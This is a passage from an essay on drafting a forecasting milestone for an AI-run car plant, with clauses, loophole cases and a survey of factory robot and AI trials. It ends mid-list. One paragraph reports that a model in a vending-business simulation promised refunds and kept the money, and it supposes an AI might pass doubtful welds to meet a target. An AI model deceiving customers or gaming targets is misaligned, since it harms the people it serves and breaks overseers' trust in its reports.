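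2. Plant: The plant can build at least 100,000 cars a year. The comparison plant is the same plant during its last full year with a normal staff. If the plant is new, the panel chooses a staffed plant of similar size that builds similar cars.
3. Work: The task includes every operation that the comparison plant did itself, wherever that operation now takes place.
4. Output: The company announces the start date and the length of the test in advance. The test lasts at least 90 days. In that time the plant builds at least 80% as many cars as the comparison plant would, and at least 30,000.
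5. Cars: A car counts if regulators have approved it as a passenger car for public roads, including motorways, and it matches the customer's order. Within six months of the test, buyers with no connection to the manufacturer buy at least 90% of the cars on normal warranty terms.
6. Quality: The share of cars that need repairs after leaving the line is at most one percentage point higher than at the comparison plant. At most one car has a production defect that could cause serious injury.
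7. Changeover: The plant introduces at least one new variant that needs changes at several stations. The AI learns the details only after the test starts.
8. Decisions: The AI sets the build order, responds to machine failures, assigns repairs, reorders parts, holds back unsafe cars and plans the changeover. After the test, the company switches off this AI for four weeks and keeps the same people. If output stays the same, the plant fails.
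9. Human help: People work at most 1% of the hours that the comparison plant needs for the same number of cars. They spend at most a tenth of those hours advising the AI, reviewing its plans or changing its software. The hours of everyone whose work keeps the plant running during the test count, wherever they work and whoever employs them. Time on standby counts too.
10. Instructions: People give the AI at most 2,000 words and 12,000 characters of ordinary prose about this plant. Linked documents, tools that make decisions for the AI and anything people told it during practice all count. Manuals that machine makers give to other customers don't count, and neither do documents that human staff used before January 1, 2027. Nobody trains the model on data from this plant before the test. Each answer to the AI's questions is at most 200 words long.
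11. Cost: Turning parts into a car costs at most 150% of what it costs the comparison plant, after adjusting for inflation.
12. Proof: The panel's auditors have access to the plant, its records and any control rooms throughout the test. If the company refuses access or destroys records, the plant fails.
13. Judges: A panel of three people with no financial interest in the result decides by majority within 12 months of the deadline.
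14. Answer: The answer is yes if a plant meets clauses 1 to 12. It is void if the only copies of the records disappear through no fault of the company and no time is left for a new test. Otherwise it is no.

### Why these numbers

| Value | Reason |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2035 | Nine years gives a carmaker time to prepare, and forecasters can still expect to see the answer |
| 100,000 cars a year | In a much smaller plant, 1% of the labour wouldn't keep even one person on duty at all times |
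| 90 days | The AI has to live with the results of its own decisions |
| 80% of earlier output | The plant can lose some time to the changeover and to faults the AI hasn't seen before |
| 30,000 cars | A plant can't pass just because demand was weak in the comparison year |
| One percentage point more repairs | Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap this large |
| One dangerous defect | A limit of zero would fail too many good plants |
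| One changeover | Engineers can't prepare the whole test in advance |
| 1% of the labour | People can deal with emergencies and a few awkward jobs but can't run the plant |
| 2,000 words | This is about the length of a briefing for a new plant manager |
| 150% of the cost | The plant may be expensive, but not absurdly so |
| Three judges | One each can cover manufacturing, AI and accounting, and there are no ties |

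A plant with the minimum capacity would have to run for about 135 days, because it builds only 20,000 cars in 90 days at 80% of its normal rate.

Clause 4 refers to the comparison plant's actual output, not its capacity, because staffed plants often run well below capacity. Assembly Magazine's *U.S. Automakers Fast Achieving Parity in Efficiency* (2006) reports that Ford's North American plants ran at 79% of their potential output in 2005. Those plants would have failed a test that required 80% of capacity, even with all their workers present.

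Even a large changeover needn't push output below 80%. In early 2025 Tesla stopped building the Model Y at four sites to retool for a new version (Fortune, 2025). Tesla (2025) said it lost several weeks of production, but it still built 362,615 vehicles that quarter, about 84% of the 433,371 it built in the same quarter a year earlier (Lahiri, 2025). A factory should lose less time when it introduces a new variant of an existing car.

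The original idea for clause 6 was "no worse than the comparison plant", but a plant that was exactly as good would then fail about half the time by chance. The clause also has to separate the plant's mistakes from the designers'. JD Power's *Porsche Ranks Highest Overall in Initial Quality* (2026) measures problems per 100 vehicles in the first 90 days of ownership. Its total includes trouble with infotainment systems, much of which an assembly plant can't prevent. JD Power's awards for individual plants count only defects and malfunctions, not design problems, according to AutoInformed. A panel could use the same distinction when checking the company's repair records.

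The 1% limit depends heavily on the comparison plant's hours. Henry's *China speed reshapes global vehicle manufacturing* describes a Xiaomi plant that makes 1,000 cars a day with two shifts of 1,000 workers each. If shifts last eight hours, each car takes 16 hours of labor, and 1% is just under 10 minutes. For the whole United States in 2025, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours Worked for Manufacturing* (2026) gives 603.6 million hours of work in vehicle manufacturing, and the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026) gives 10.18 million vehicles. That is about 59 hours per vehicle, and 1% is about 36 minutes. The national figure includes trucks and all kinds of staff, so the two aren't directly comparable. But a company that could pick its own comparison plant might more than triple the labor time it is allowed per car, so clause 2 fixes the comparison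 for an existing plant and has the panel choose it for a new one.

### Ten claims and their verdicts

The closest precedent for these clauses is probably the Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA (2006) reports that in the first race, in March 2004, the best of 15 vehicles covered about 7 of the 142 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. The organisers had to settle several questions that a factory test also raises, including those about remote control, advance preparation and safety staff.

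In each case below, a company claims to have met the milestone. Unless the table says otherwise, its plant builds 30,000 cars in 90 days, a comparable staffed plant would need 900,000 hours to build as many, and the company meets every other limit.

| Claim | What happened | Verdict | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed automated line | Ordinary control programs make every decision, and a language model writes the daily report | No | 8 |
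| 2. Workers with earpieces | 300 people follow the AI's spoken instructions for 150,000 hours | No | 9 |
| 3. Robots steered from abroad | 40 operators are on duty at all times, for 86,400 hours | No | 9 |
| 4. Imported kits | The plant bolts together painted bodies and parts from abroad, as it always has | Yes | 3 |
| 5. Uncounted repair crew | A crew spends 6,000 extra hours overhauling machines just before the test, and people work 8,500 hours during it | Yes | 9 |
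| 6. Short prompt, long manual | A 200-word prompt links to 40,000 pages that the company wrote for the AI | No | 10 |
| 7. Tuned model | Engineers train the model for a year on this plant's data | No | 10 |
| 8. Press release | The company announces success but admits no auditors | No | 12 |
| 9. Three-week stoppage | The plant stops for 21 days, recovers, and runs at its normal rate for the other 69 | No | 4 |
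| 10. Safety officer | People work 8,000 hours, and the law requires an officer on site at all times, who never acts | No | 9 |

The fixed line does not count, because its engineers made the decisions before the test and it carries on as before during the four weeks without the AI. DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules* exclude a similar kind of success, giving the example of an extremely large vehicle that drives in a straight line and crushes whatever is in its way. It could reach the finish without any of the intelligent driving that DARPA wanted. The imagined robots in *The Start Button Problem*, which redesign a car when a part is missing, would be making decisions. But under clause 5, their car would count only if the regulators' approval still covered it and it was what the customer had ordered.

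The earpiece workers and the remote operators both use far more than the 9,000 hours allowed. DARPA set its limit on human help at zero, which was workable in a race that lasted at most ten hours. Teams could not send their vehicles any signals, and touching a vehicle with remotely controlled equipment counted as human contact.

At 2,000 characters a page, the 40,000-page manual contains 80 million characters, more than 6,000 times the limit. But the verdict doesn't depend mainly on length, because the AI could read all the pages if they were the machine makers' standard manuals.

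The answer would still be no even if the press release were true. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a similar case, a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which refused to comment for security reasons, so the contract resolved no. The department had no stake in the contract, whereas a carmaker that wants a yes can let outsiders into its factory to check. The alternative is to judge by appearances, which can be misleading. Hansen (2026), in *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai’s Georgia plant, but they can’t do everything*, reports that cars there go through many steps without a person in sight, although people still have crucial roles.

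Without clauses like these, several of the claims would be hard to reject. Gartner doesn't define the "fully automated vehicle assembly" that it predicts for 2030. It also expects new jobs in AI oversight, robot maintenance and software, but doesn't say how many of those jobs a fully automated plant could have. Someone could reasonably count the fixed line, the kit plant or the plant with the repair crew as fulfilling the prediction.

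### Repairing the clauses

DARPA's chief judge could change the rules at any time, partly to exclude entries that might win without showing the ability the agency was looking for. The writer of a forecast question can't rely on later changes. Metaculus strongly discourages them after a question opens, because people have already made forecasts under the old wording. The writer therefore has to find the bad verdicts before the question opens, and the ten cases reveal five problems.

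The kit plant passes because clause 3 only requires a plant to do what it did before. This plant never pressed, welded or painted anything, so the AI only has to take over final assembly. The simplest fix is to list the operations that every plant must include. This also excludes ordinary plants that buy their body panels from elsewhere, which is a disadvantage, but the milestone is supposed to cover everything from sheet metal to finished car.

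The definition counts the repair crew's hours only if the crew works during the test, and this crew finishes the day before. The fix is to also count unusual amounts of maintenance just before and just after the test. A company could still install new machines instead of overhauling old ones, but it would then have to include their depreciation in the cost per car.

Clause 10 rules out the tuned model but not a model that engineers had trained on an identical plant next door or on a detailed simulation. DARPA seems to have tightened its rule on advance preparation. In the April 2003 rules, the ban on surveying the route covered only the last two hours before the start. For the 2005 race, DARPA closed the whole area to teams ten weeks ahead and revealed the exact route two hours before each team's start.

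The plant with the stoppage builds 28,750 cars, 1,250 too few to pass. Failing the plant is undesirable if the AI found the fault, arranged the repair and got production back to its normal rate, because the test is largely meant to measure whether an AI can do that. The result also depends on the test length the company happened to announce. Over 120 days, the same plant would build 41,250 cars and need only 40,000. A company should therefore be able to extend the test, as long as the bad weeks still count.

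A stop that the judges order is different, because it isn't the plant's fault. In the 2005 race, DARPA stopped a truck called TerraMax at sunset, about 80 miles into the course, to protect the crew following it. Officials let it continue because they thought it could still finish within ten hours of driving. It completed the course, but its average speed of 10.2 miles an hour implies that it took about 13 hours. Counting only driving time gave TerraMax a fair chance without relaxing the limit.

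The safety officer's 2,160 hours bring the total to 10,160, so the plant fails even though the AI ran it well within the budget. DARPA avoided this problem by having its own staff follow each vehicle with an emergency stop, so the teams could not use the safety staff as helpers. The factory panel could appoint the safety officer in the same way.

| Case | Before | After | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
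| 4. Kits | "The task includes every operation that the comparison plant did itself, wherever that operation now takes place." | Add: "It always includes pressing panels, welding, painting and final assembly." | No |
| 5. Repair crew | "The hours of everyone whose work keeps the plant running during the test count" | Add: "Repair hours in the month before and the month after also count if they exceed the comparison plant's monthly average. Only the excess counts." | No, at 14,500 hours |
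| 7. Model tuned on a copy of the plant | "Nobody trains the model on data from this plant before the test." | "Nobody trains the model on data from this plant, a plant with the same layout or a simulation of either before the test." | No |
| 9. Stoppage | "The test lasts at least 90 days." | Add: "The company may extend it once, by up to 30 days, and every limit then applies to the whole period. Time when the panel stops the plant doesn't count." | Yes, if the company extends the test |
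| 10. Safety officer | "Time on standby counts too." | Add: "A safety officer's shift doesn't count if the law requires the post, the panel appoints the officer, and the officer does nothing else for the plant and never has to act." | Yes, at 8,000 hours |

The last repair gives a company a reason to argue that the law requires more posts than it does, so the panel should agree on the list of posts before the test.

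### Three graded versions

Some forecasters will find the milestone far too hard to be interesting, and others will find it too easy. Graded versions are useful to both groups. They use the repaired wording and differ only in these numbers:

| Number | Looser | Main | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the comparison plant's output | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Minimum number of cars | 15,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
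| Changeovers | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Human help, as a share of normal hours | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Words of instructions | 5,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost, as a share of the comparison plant's | 200% | 150% | 100% |

The character limit for the looser version rises to 30,000, in line with its word limit. The stricter version keeps its 2,000-word limit because a tighter one would mostly test how well the AI guesses.

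Every plant that passes the stricter version also passes the main one, and every plant that passes the main one also passes the looser one. A forecaster who gives the stricter version a higher probability than the main one has therefore made a mistake. All three versions have the same minimum length to preserve this ordering. If the stricter version used a year-long test, a plant could do badly in its first three months, improve, and reach the required average for the year. It would then pass the year-long test after failing the 90-day test that began on the same date.

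The plant with 40 remote operators uses 9.6% of normal labour, so it passes the looser version, which allows 10%, as long as the operators mostly carry out the AI's decisions. A drafter who finds this unacceptable could lower the limit to 5%. The plant with earpiece workers uses about 17% and fails all three versions. The stricter version allows a plant that builds 35,625 cars about 1,070 hours of human help, roughly half of what one round-the-clock safety officer works. Without the repair to clause 9, that version would therefore be impossible to meet wherever the law requires such an officer.

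*Best practices for question writing* recommends choosing numbers that leave forecasters as uncertain as possible, and warns against extreme ones. Its example is a question about when machines could do 100% of jobs. The answer might be very different for 99.999%, because a few odd jobs could be surprisingly hard to automate for uninteresting reasons. Limiting human help to 0% would create the same problem. If a trial group of forecasters gives all three versions nearly the same probability, the drafter should move the numbers further apart.

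### A checklist for drafters

Most of this checklist follows from the clauses and cases, but a few items come from guides for question writers. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* advises writers to decide what event counts and to name the document that would prove it. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* calls for absolute dates and, for distant deadlines, prices adjusted for inflation. It also warns against criteria that refer to another question's criteria, because forecasters may misread the combination.

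Drafters should also check whether someone with a bet could change the answer. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a market on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. Deleted tweets reduced the count, so someone tipped him during a live stream and offered him more money to delete some. He deleted many, and at least one trader made $30,000. If the milestone allowed no human help, any worker in the car plant could likewise change the answer by helping once.

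1. Write down in one sentence what a yes should show, and remove any clause that doesn't help to show it.
2. Make the headline claim no more and no less than the clauses.
3. Give the deadline as a calendar date with a time zone, and set a later date for the proof.
4. List the operations the plant must carry out, and check whether a company could move them to a supplier.
5. Name the comparison plant and year, or say who chooses them, and count its hours in the same way as the AI-run plant's.
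6. Set output as a share of normal production and as a minimum number of cars.
7. Allow for chance in every limit on defects.
8. List the decisions the AI must make, and include a way to find out whether it really made them.
9. Count human help on site, off site and on standby, and unusual repairs just before or after the test.
10. Count instructions in prompts, links, tools, training and earlier conversations.
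11. For each limit, name the record that would prove it, who keeps it and what replaces it if it is lost.
12. Write down the answer if nobody tries, if the company refuses access, if the plant stops and if records disappear.
13. Choose judges with no stake in the answer, and name a deputy for each.
14. Check whether one person could cheaply force a yes or a no.
15. Give the ten cases, and the five easiest ways to cheat, to two people who didn't write the clauses. Wherever their verdicts differ, rewrite the clause.
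16. Check that every stricter version implies the looser ones.
17. Finish all changes before anyone makes a forecast.

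## What AI and robots have managed in factories so far

No carmaker seems to have tried anything like the factory milestone yet. So far, robots do single jobs in working car plants, some factories make products simpler than cars with very few people, and language models do parts of a manager's or engineer's work, mostly in tests. Physical work and management are worth judging separately because a system can be good at one and very bad at the other.

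Most recent news about physical work concerns humanoid robots, but factories already have many ordinary robots. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) cites an industry count of five million in 2025, 9% more than the year before. Companies hope humanoids will take over jobs that people still do because the parts aren't in exactly the same place each time.

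| Trial | Task | Duration | Success rate | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW, 2025 | Loading sheet metal for welding | Over 1,250 hours | Only a target, above 99% | Only a target, no interventions |
| Figure 03 at BMW, 2026 | Sorting parts onto a trolley | Still running | Not given | Not given |
| Xiaomi, March 2026 | Loading nuts | 3 hours | 90.2% | Supervised |
| Xiaomi, July 2026 | Loading nuts | Not given | 98% | Some, amount not given |
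| Xiaomi, November 2026 | Sorting console side covers | 8 hours | Not given | None, according to Xiaomi |
| AGIBOT G2 | One 20-second operation | Over 140 hours in total | Over 99.9% | "Minimal" |
| Figure in 30 homes, September 2026 | Tidying, folding towels, making beds | 420 trials | 56% | Any safety intervention counted as a failure |

All of these figures come from the companies that made or used the robots.

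### One job at BMW

The longest of these trials was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. A humanoid called Figure 02, made by the Californian company Figure, took three sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where ordinary robots welded them. It had 84 seconds for each cycle, including 37 for loading, and had to place the parts to within 5 millimetres. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts. BMW Group (2026) also puts the number of cars at more than 30,000. The robot therefore loaded about three parts per car, which is one cycle of a single job.

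Figure set two targets for each shift. The robot should load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and nobody should have to pause or reset it. The company's account doesn't give the results for either target, but it mentions logging interventions, so there were presumably some. A ten-hour shift has room for about 428 cycles, so a robot could get four of them wrong and still meet the accuracy target.

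The published totals of 30,000 cycles in 1,250 hours work out to about 150 seconds per cycle. At 84 seconds each, the same cycles would have taken 700 hours. The extra time could be slow work, practice or waiting for the line, and the totals don't show which.

People also prepared the plant and repaired the robot. According to Salvador, BMW added safety barriers and partitions and improved the plant's 5G coverage. The robot's forearm failed more often than any other part, but Figure doesn't report how many hours people spent repairing it.

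Figure at first claimed more for this trial than BMW did. In February 2025, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said a "fleet" of its robots was already performing "end-to-end operations" for the carmaker. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until sometime in March, one robot had only practised outside production hours. After that, a single robot did the same limited task while the line was running.

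In 2026 BMW began testing the next model, Figure 03, on a harder job called sequencing. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot places them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) explains that fixed movements don't work because parts shift, turn and hide one another. The robot also has to keep its balance while stepping with parts in both hands, and then pull a heavy cart.

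Figure 03 can work for four to five hours before it has to charge, at which point a second robot can take over (Automotive Logistics, *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*). BMW told the magazine that it was still validating the job and gave no target for the number of robots. In August, Ulrich Wieland, who runs logistics at the plant, said the robots are "still slower than humans" (Carscoops, *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*). BMW is also running a pilot in Leipzig, where it plans to try humanoids in car production and battery and component manufacturing (Leggett, 2026, *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany*).

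Sequencing is a logistics job, so even if Figure 03 could do all of it, people would still take the parts off the trolley and fit them to the car.

### Xiaomi's 98% and its eight-hour shift

Xiaomi's eight-hour shift and 98% success rate come from different jobs, so they can't be combined to claim that a robot works an eight-hour shift with 98% success.

In the first trial, in March 2026, two humanoid robots spent three hours loading self-tapping nuts at Xiaomi's electric car plant and succeeded 90.2% of the time. TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) calls the trial a supervised "internship". A car leaves the line every 76 seconds, and Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, said the robots could keep up. He added that they weren't yet doing an official job, according to Supercar Blondie's *Xiaomi's humanoid robot has just completed complex EV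 assembly task*.

By July the success rate at the nut station had risen to 98%, one percentage point below the human rate. TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) also reports a 90% success rate at each of two new jobs: sorting side panels for the centre console, and folding and returning parts bins.

The eight-hour shift followed in November, at the station for sorting console panels. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) reports that the robot met the station's production requirement for the day and corrected its own errors. *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) reports that Xiaomi claims nobody had to intervene, but didn't say how many parts the robots sorted or how often they succeeded. The most recent success rate for this job is still the 90% from July. At one car every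 76 seconds, eight hours is enough for about 379 cars, and a 90% rate would mean about 38 mistakes. The robots may have become much better since July, or they may have made dozens of mistakes and corrected most of them, and either would be a good sign for the milestone.

All About Industries' *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* points out that Xiaomi hasn't explained how many cycles the 98% success rate covers, what counted as an error, or how it treated rework and human intervention. If the figure came from another three-hour run, it would rest on about 142 cycles and three failures, and the true failure rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 6%. Even at 98%, a robot fails twice as often as a worker who fails 1% of the time. People still had to intervene in July, according to Parolari's *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela* (2026).

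Still, the robots' failure rate fell by about four-fifths in four months. That is fast progress, though only on one job.

### Hyundai's plan and trials elsewhere

Hyundai Motor Group, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, has the most detailed public plan. It intends its Atlas humanoids to start sequencing parts in 2028 and assembling components by 2030, and it wants to be able to build 30,000 robots a year by 2028. *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, The Korea Times, 2026) reports that about 25,000 Atlas robots should go to Hyundai and Kia lines over the next few years.

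The robots will first train at a centre in Georgia that imitates a car plant. It began pilot operations in June 2026 and was in full operation by September. Hyundai Motor Group plans to retrain the robots there on data from the real plant, so that they learn from their mistakes on the line. Even a company that owns its robot supplier expects the robots to sort parts for about two years before they start assembly, though this is a plan and not yet evidence of what Atlas can do. Simpler machines already do some of the moving at Hyundai's Georgia plant, including mobile robots that, according to Hansen, carry cars at the end of the assembly line.

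Carscoops lists several other trials. Mercedes is testing humanoids from Apptronik for sorting and handling components. GM is trying arms and hands without legs, and Renault has introduced a headless robot. Tesla has stopped building two car models in part of its California factory to make room to produce its own humanoid, Optimus.

Ben Armstrong, who heads an industrial research centre at MIT, thinks humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines could do many of these jobs more cheaply. He may well be right, but the milestone doesn't specify the shape of the robots, so a plant full of cheap robot arms on rails could pass.

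In trials at BMW, Mercedes, Hyundai and Xiaomi, robots mostly fetch, sort and load parts. The trials don't include installing a wiring harness or repairing another robot that has broken down in a cramped space.

AGIBOT, a Chinese robot maker, reports a higher success rate in a company release carried by AAP. Its G2 robot succeeded more than 99.9% of the time on a production line, with over 140 hours of continuous operation in total and less than 4% of time lost to stoppages. Installation took 36 hours. Each operation took 19 to 20 seconds, but the line handled up to 310 units an hour, or about one every 12 seconds, so the robot must have handled more than one unit at a time or worked alongside others. If the line ran at that rate throughout, it processed about 43,000 units and failed on up to 43 of them, or about one every three hours. AGIBOT describes "minimal human intervention" but doesn't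 specify whether a person dealt with each failure.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

A robot that has practised one job at one station for months may be useless when the job changes, so the milestone includes a changeover. The best recent evidence on how robots handle new surroundings comes from houses.

In September 2026 Figure tested a model called Helix 2.5 in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that its robots had never entered. The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to 凤凰网's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026).

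华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, with no partial credit. A trial also failed if a person intervened even once for safety. The robots had already learned the three tasks elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new.

Figure compared this with a model that had the same design and training on the three tasks but had not first learned from Index, the company's large dataset of human behaviour. That model succeeded only 9% of the time. This fairly well-controlled comparison suggests that general experience of how people move and handle things carries over to new places.

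A small difference in the success rate at each step can make a large difference in the success rate for the whole task. Suppose a robot has to pick up 14 toys, with the same chance of success for each. It would have to succeed with about 96% of toys to clear the whole room 56% of the time, but with only about 84% to clear it 9% of the time. This is only illustrative, since Figure's rates cover all three tasks and the robot can fail in ways that don't involve toys.

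This test comes closer than most to Newman's laundry milestone. But Newman wanted the robot to succeed consistently, and 56% isn't consistent.

The comparison with Figure's previous model, Helix 02, may be the more encouraging result for a car plant. Helix 02 needed data from the place where it would work. 凤凰网 reports that Helix 2.5 matched the older model's single-site success rate in the 30 new homes, with half as much training data for the tasks. If the same held in factories, a changeover would need much less practice. A factory is also tidier than a living room, and a robot there can repeat a new job hundreds of times a day. But mistakes matter more on a production line than in tidying a home.

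### What 98% per step means for a whole car

Suppose robots have to carry out 500 operations on each car, and each operation succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a car gets through all of them without an error is

0.98⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 4 in 100,000. In the running example's test of 30,000 cars, about one car would be free of errors.

A 98% success rate can still be useful. Xiaomi says its human workers succeed about 99% of the time at the nut station. If people did all 500 operations that well, only 0.7% of cars would be free of errors. Ordinary plants still sell nearly all the cars they build because workers notice and remove crooked nuts, and inspectors catch many of the remaining mistakes.

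Let *f* be the failure rate for each operation and *r* the share of failures that robots detect and repair without help. The chance of a car with no remaining errors is then

(1 − *f*(1 − *r*))⁵⁰⁰

| Success per operation | Errors per car | Good cars with no repairs | Good cars if robots fix 90% of errors | Good cars if robots fix 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 10 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 99% | 5 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
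| 99.9% | 0.5 | 61% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 99.99% | 0.05 | 95% | 99.5% | 99.95% |

Repairing nine errors out of ten does as much good as making a tenth as many, and it may be easier. If a robot always notices a failure and can try twice more, with the same 98% chance of success each time, it fails only 8 times in a million operations. About 99.6% of cars would then come out right. The difficulty lies in noticing every failure and in handling those that a second attempt can't undo, such as a snapped clip or a scratched door.

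Staying within the human help budget depends heavily on how many errors the robots can fix themselves. If they succeed at 98% of operations, they will make 300,000 errors while building 30,000 cars in 90 days, or one every 26 seconds. If people had to fix them all within the budget of 9,000 hours, they would have 108 seconds for each, including the walk to the station, and no time for anything else. If robots fixed 99% of the errors, people would have three hours for each of the remaining 3,000.

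The plant would need to be far better at detecting dangerous errors. If 20 of the 500 operations affect safety, the plant performs 600,000 safety-related operations during the test. At a 2% failure rate, 12,000 of these go wrong. The milestone allows one dangerous defect, so the plant would have to catch about 99.99% of these errors before the cars left.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they may cluster. A worn gripper, for example, might spoil the same operation on 200 cars in a row and leave the rest unaffected. Error-free cars would then be more common than the formula implies. The average would still be ten errors per car, with the same amount of repair work, except that a plant could prevent many errors at once by replacing the gripper. The figure of 500 is only an example. It should cover the jobs that robots take over from people, since welding robots already do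 their own work much more reliably.

Trial reports would therefore be far more useful if they gave the number of errors the robot made, how many it noticed and how many a person had to fix, instead of a headline success rate. Xiaomi's claim that its robots corrected their own errors for eight hours may matter more than the 98%, but the company gave no numbers for it.

### Factories that run in the dark

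Some factories have run with almost no people for decades. The best-known of these "lights-out" factories belongs to FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots. Robots in its plants near Mount Fuji have built other robots since the early 2000s, about 50 a day, and can run for up to 30 days without supervision. Philips makes electric razors with 128 robot arms in Drachten, in the Netherlands. In 2024 Xiaomi opened a phone factory in Beijing with a capacity of about ten million phones a year, and said the factory could run around the clock without production workers.

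These products are much easier to build automatically than a car. A razor or a phone is small, and its maker produces huge numbers of nearly identical ones, so engineers can design the product and the machines that make it together. FANUC's robots are larger, but they have fewer options than a car. A car has long, floppy cables, an interior that a robot has to reach into, and thousands of possible combinations of options.

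The term "lights-out" also refers only to the production floor, so a lights-out factory can still have employees. The Philips plant is often described as having nine people, who check the quality of finished razors. According to a 2012 account, it had several dozen workers on each shift, about a tenth as many as a sister factory in China that made razors by hand. Both could be right if the nine are only the inspectors. With a tenth of normal labour, the plant would be on the borderline of the looser version of the milestone, but would use ten times the labour that the main version allows.

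Few public figures cover maintenance and logistics. FANUC's thirty-day runs without supervision still depend on people, who service the machines between runs and bring in parts that other factories made. An auditor would want the labour hours for the whole quarter, including those spent preparing for the unattended run.

These factories also need little AI, because their engineers decided in advance what each machine would do. A car plant run the same way would fail the milestone's clause on decisions.

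### Planning how to make a part

On the management side, one small test covered work close to a production engineer's. In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, Andy, a mechanical engineer and co-founder of the company Amodo, gave language models engineering drawings of two parts. The models had to plan how to make each part on a lathe, which spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. They had to choose the metal bar, the tools, the order of operations and the position of each cut.

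A scoring program applied 30 to 50 pass-or-fail checks to each plan. A plan usually has to pass all of them to be safe to use, because an early mistake ruins what follows. For example, if the machinist doesn't support the far end of the bar, the bar bends and every later measurement is wrong. Andy found that even plans scoring over 95% usually contained at least one error that would spoil the part.

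Models sometimes produced a working plan for the simpler part, but none did so for the harder one. Claude Opus 4.6 in particular often reasoned at length without giving an answer that the program could score. The models avoided some mistakes that a beginner might make. For example, none of them chose the available bar that was long enough for the part but left only 5 millimetres to hold it by. Their typical mistakes were more ordinary, such as leaving out a step that they had handled correctly elsewhere.

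Andy then let the models review their own plans, with no guidance, with a short reminder, or with 20 lines of hints about common mistakes. Their scores didn't improve. This is worrying because a factory depends heavily on catching errors. But the models could look only at a drawing and their own plan. In a plant, an AI could measure the first finished part and see whether it was wrong.

The test took one weekend, covered two parts and involved no metal. Newer models might do much better. Even if a model got a perfect score, Andy expects that building a mostly automated machine shop would bring plenty of unforeseen problems in getting the equipment to work together.

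### Running a small business

A vending machine is about the simplest business an AI can run, with stock, prices, suppliers and customers but no production. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shelves. The shop lost money. Customers talked the model into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than they cost. For a while it also told people to pay into an account that didn't exist.

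Later that year, newer models with better tools mostly stopped making a loss, although staff could still persuade them to agree to bad deals.

Models have done better in simulation. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average in Andon Labs' simulation of running a vending business for a year. Its instructions were to maximise its bank balance, and it sometimes promised customers refunds and then kept the money. An AI with a target of 30,000 cars might similarly pass doubtful welds to meet it.

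The AI in the office shop made the decisions and people did the physical work, as in the car plant where workers wear earpieces. Whether the shop would stay within a limit on human labour depends on how long people spent restocking it.

### Scheduling and controlling production

Factories already use AI for parts of scheduling, as BMW does in Debrecen. Researchers have also built groups of AI agents that schedule production or diagnose faults. In their 2026 review, Ren and colleagues consider industrial uses of such agents to be at an early stage, often following workflows that people defined beforehand. They consider the agents particularly limited in deciding how a process should run and in controlling it. Many of these systems would have trouble meeting the milestone's clause on decisions.

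Ren and colleagues identify five difficulties with using AI agents in factories. Agents trained on general text lack specialised knowledge and often can't interpret a factory's sensor data. Their answers vary at random, which is tolerable in an office but can damage equipment in a plant. When several agents work together, they may have different goals or information and make conflicting decisions. Agents also lose track of long tasks in which each stage depends on the physical result of the one before, and they adapt poorly when machines wear out or conditions change.

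The first of these seems the easiest to fix, because an AI can read manuals and a plant can give it more data. Written procedures helped agents with the industrial tasks in *SkillsBench*, but the agents still failed about 60% of the time.

The fourth difficulty, handling disruptions that affect several parts of the plant, is closer to what the milestone tests. If the paint shop holds back 40 bodies because of dust, the seats for those cars reach the assembly line before the bodies do. The AI has to notice this, change the build order, tell the seat supplier and keep track of the 40 bodies over the following days. There doesn't seem to be a public test in which an AI has managed anything like this in a real car plant for weeks, with a count of how often people stepped in. Scheduling software can find a good order for tomorrow's cars, but a person usually has to enter which bodies are missing.

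## Estimating the probability and the date

The main version of the milestone asks whether a car plant will pass the test by the end of 2035. Nobody has tried yet, so a forecaster can't simply count earlier passes and failures. One workable procedure has four steps:

1. Look at how similar projects turned out. Forecasters call such a group of cases a reference class.
2. Split the event into the things that all have to happen, and estimate each one.
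3. Adjust for recent evidence.
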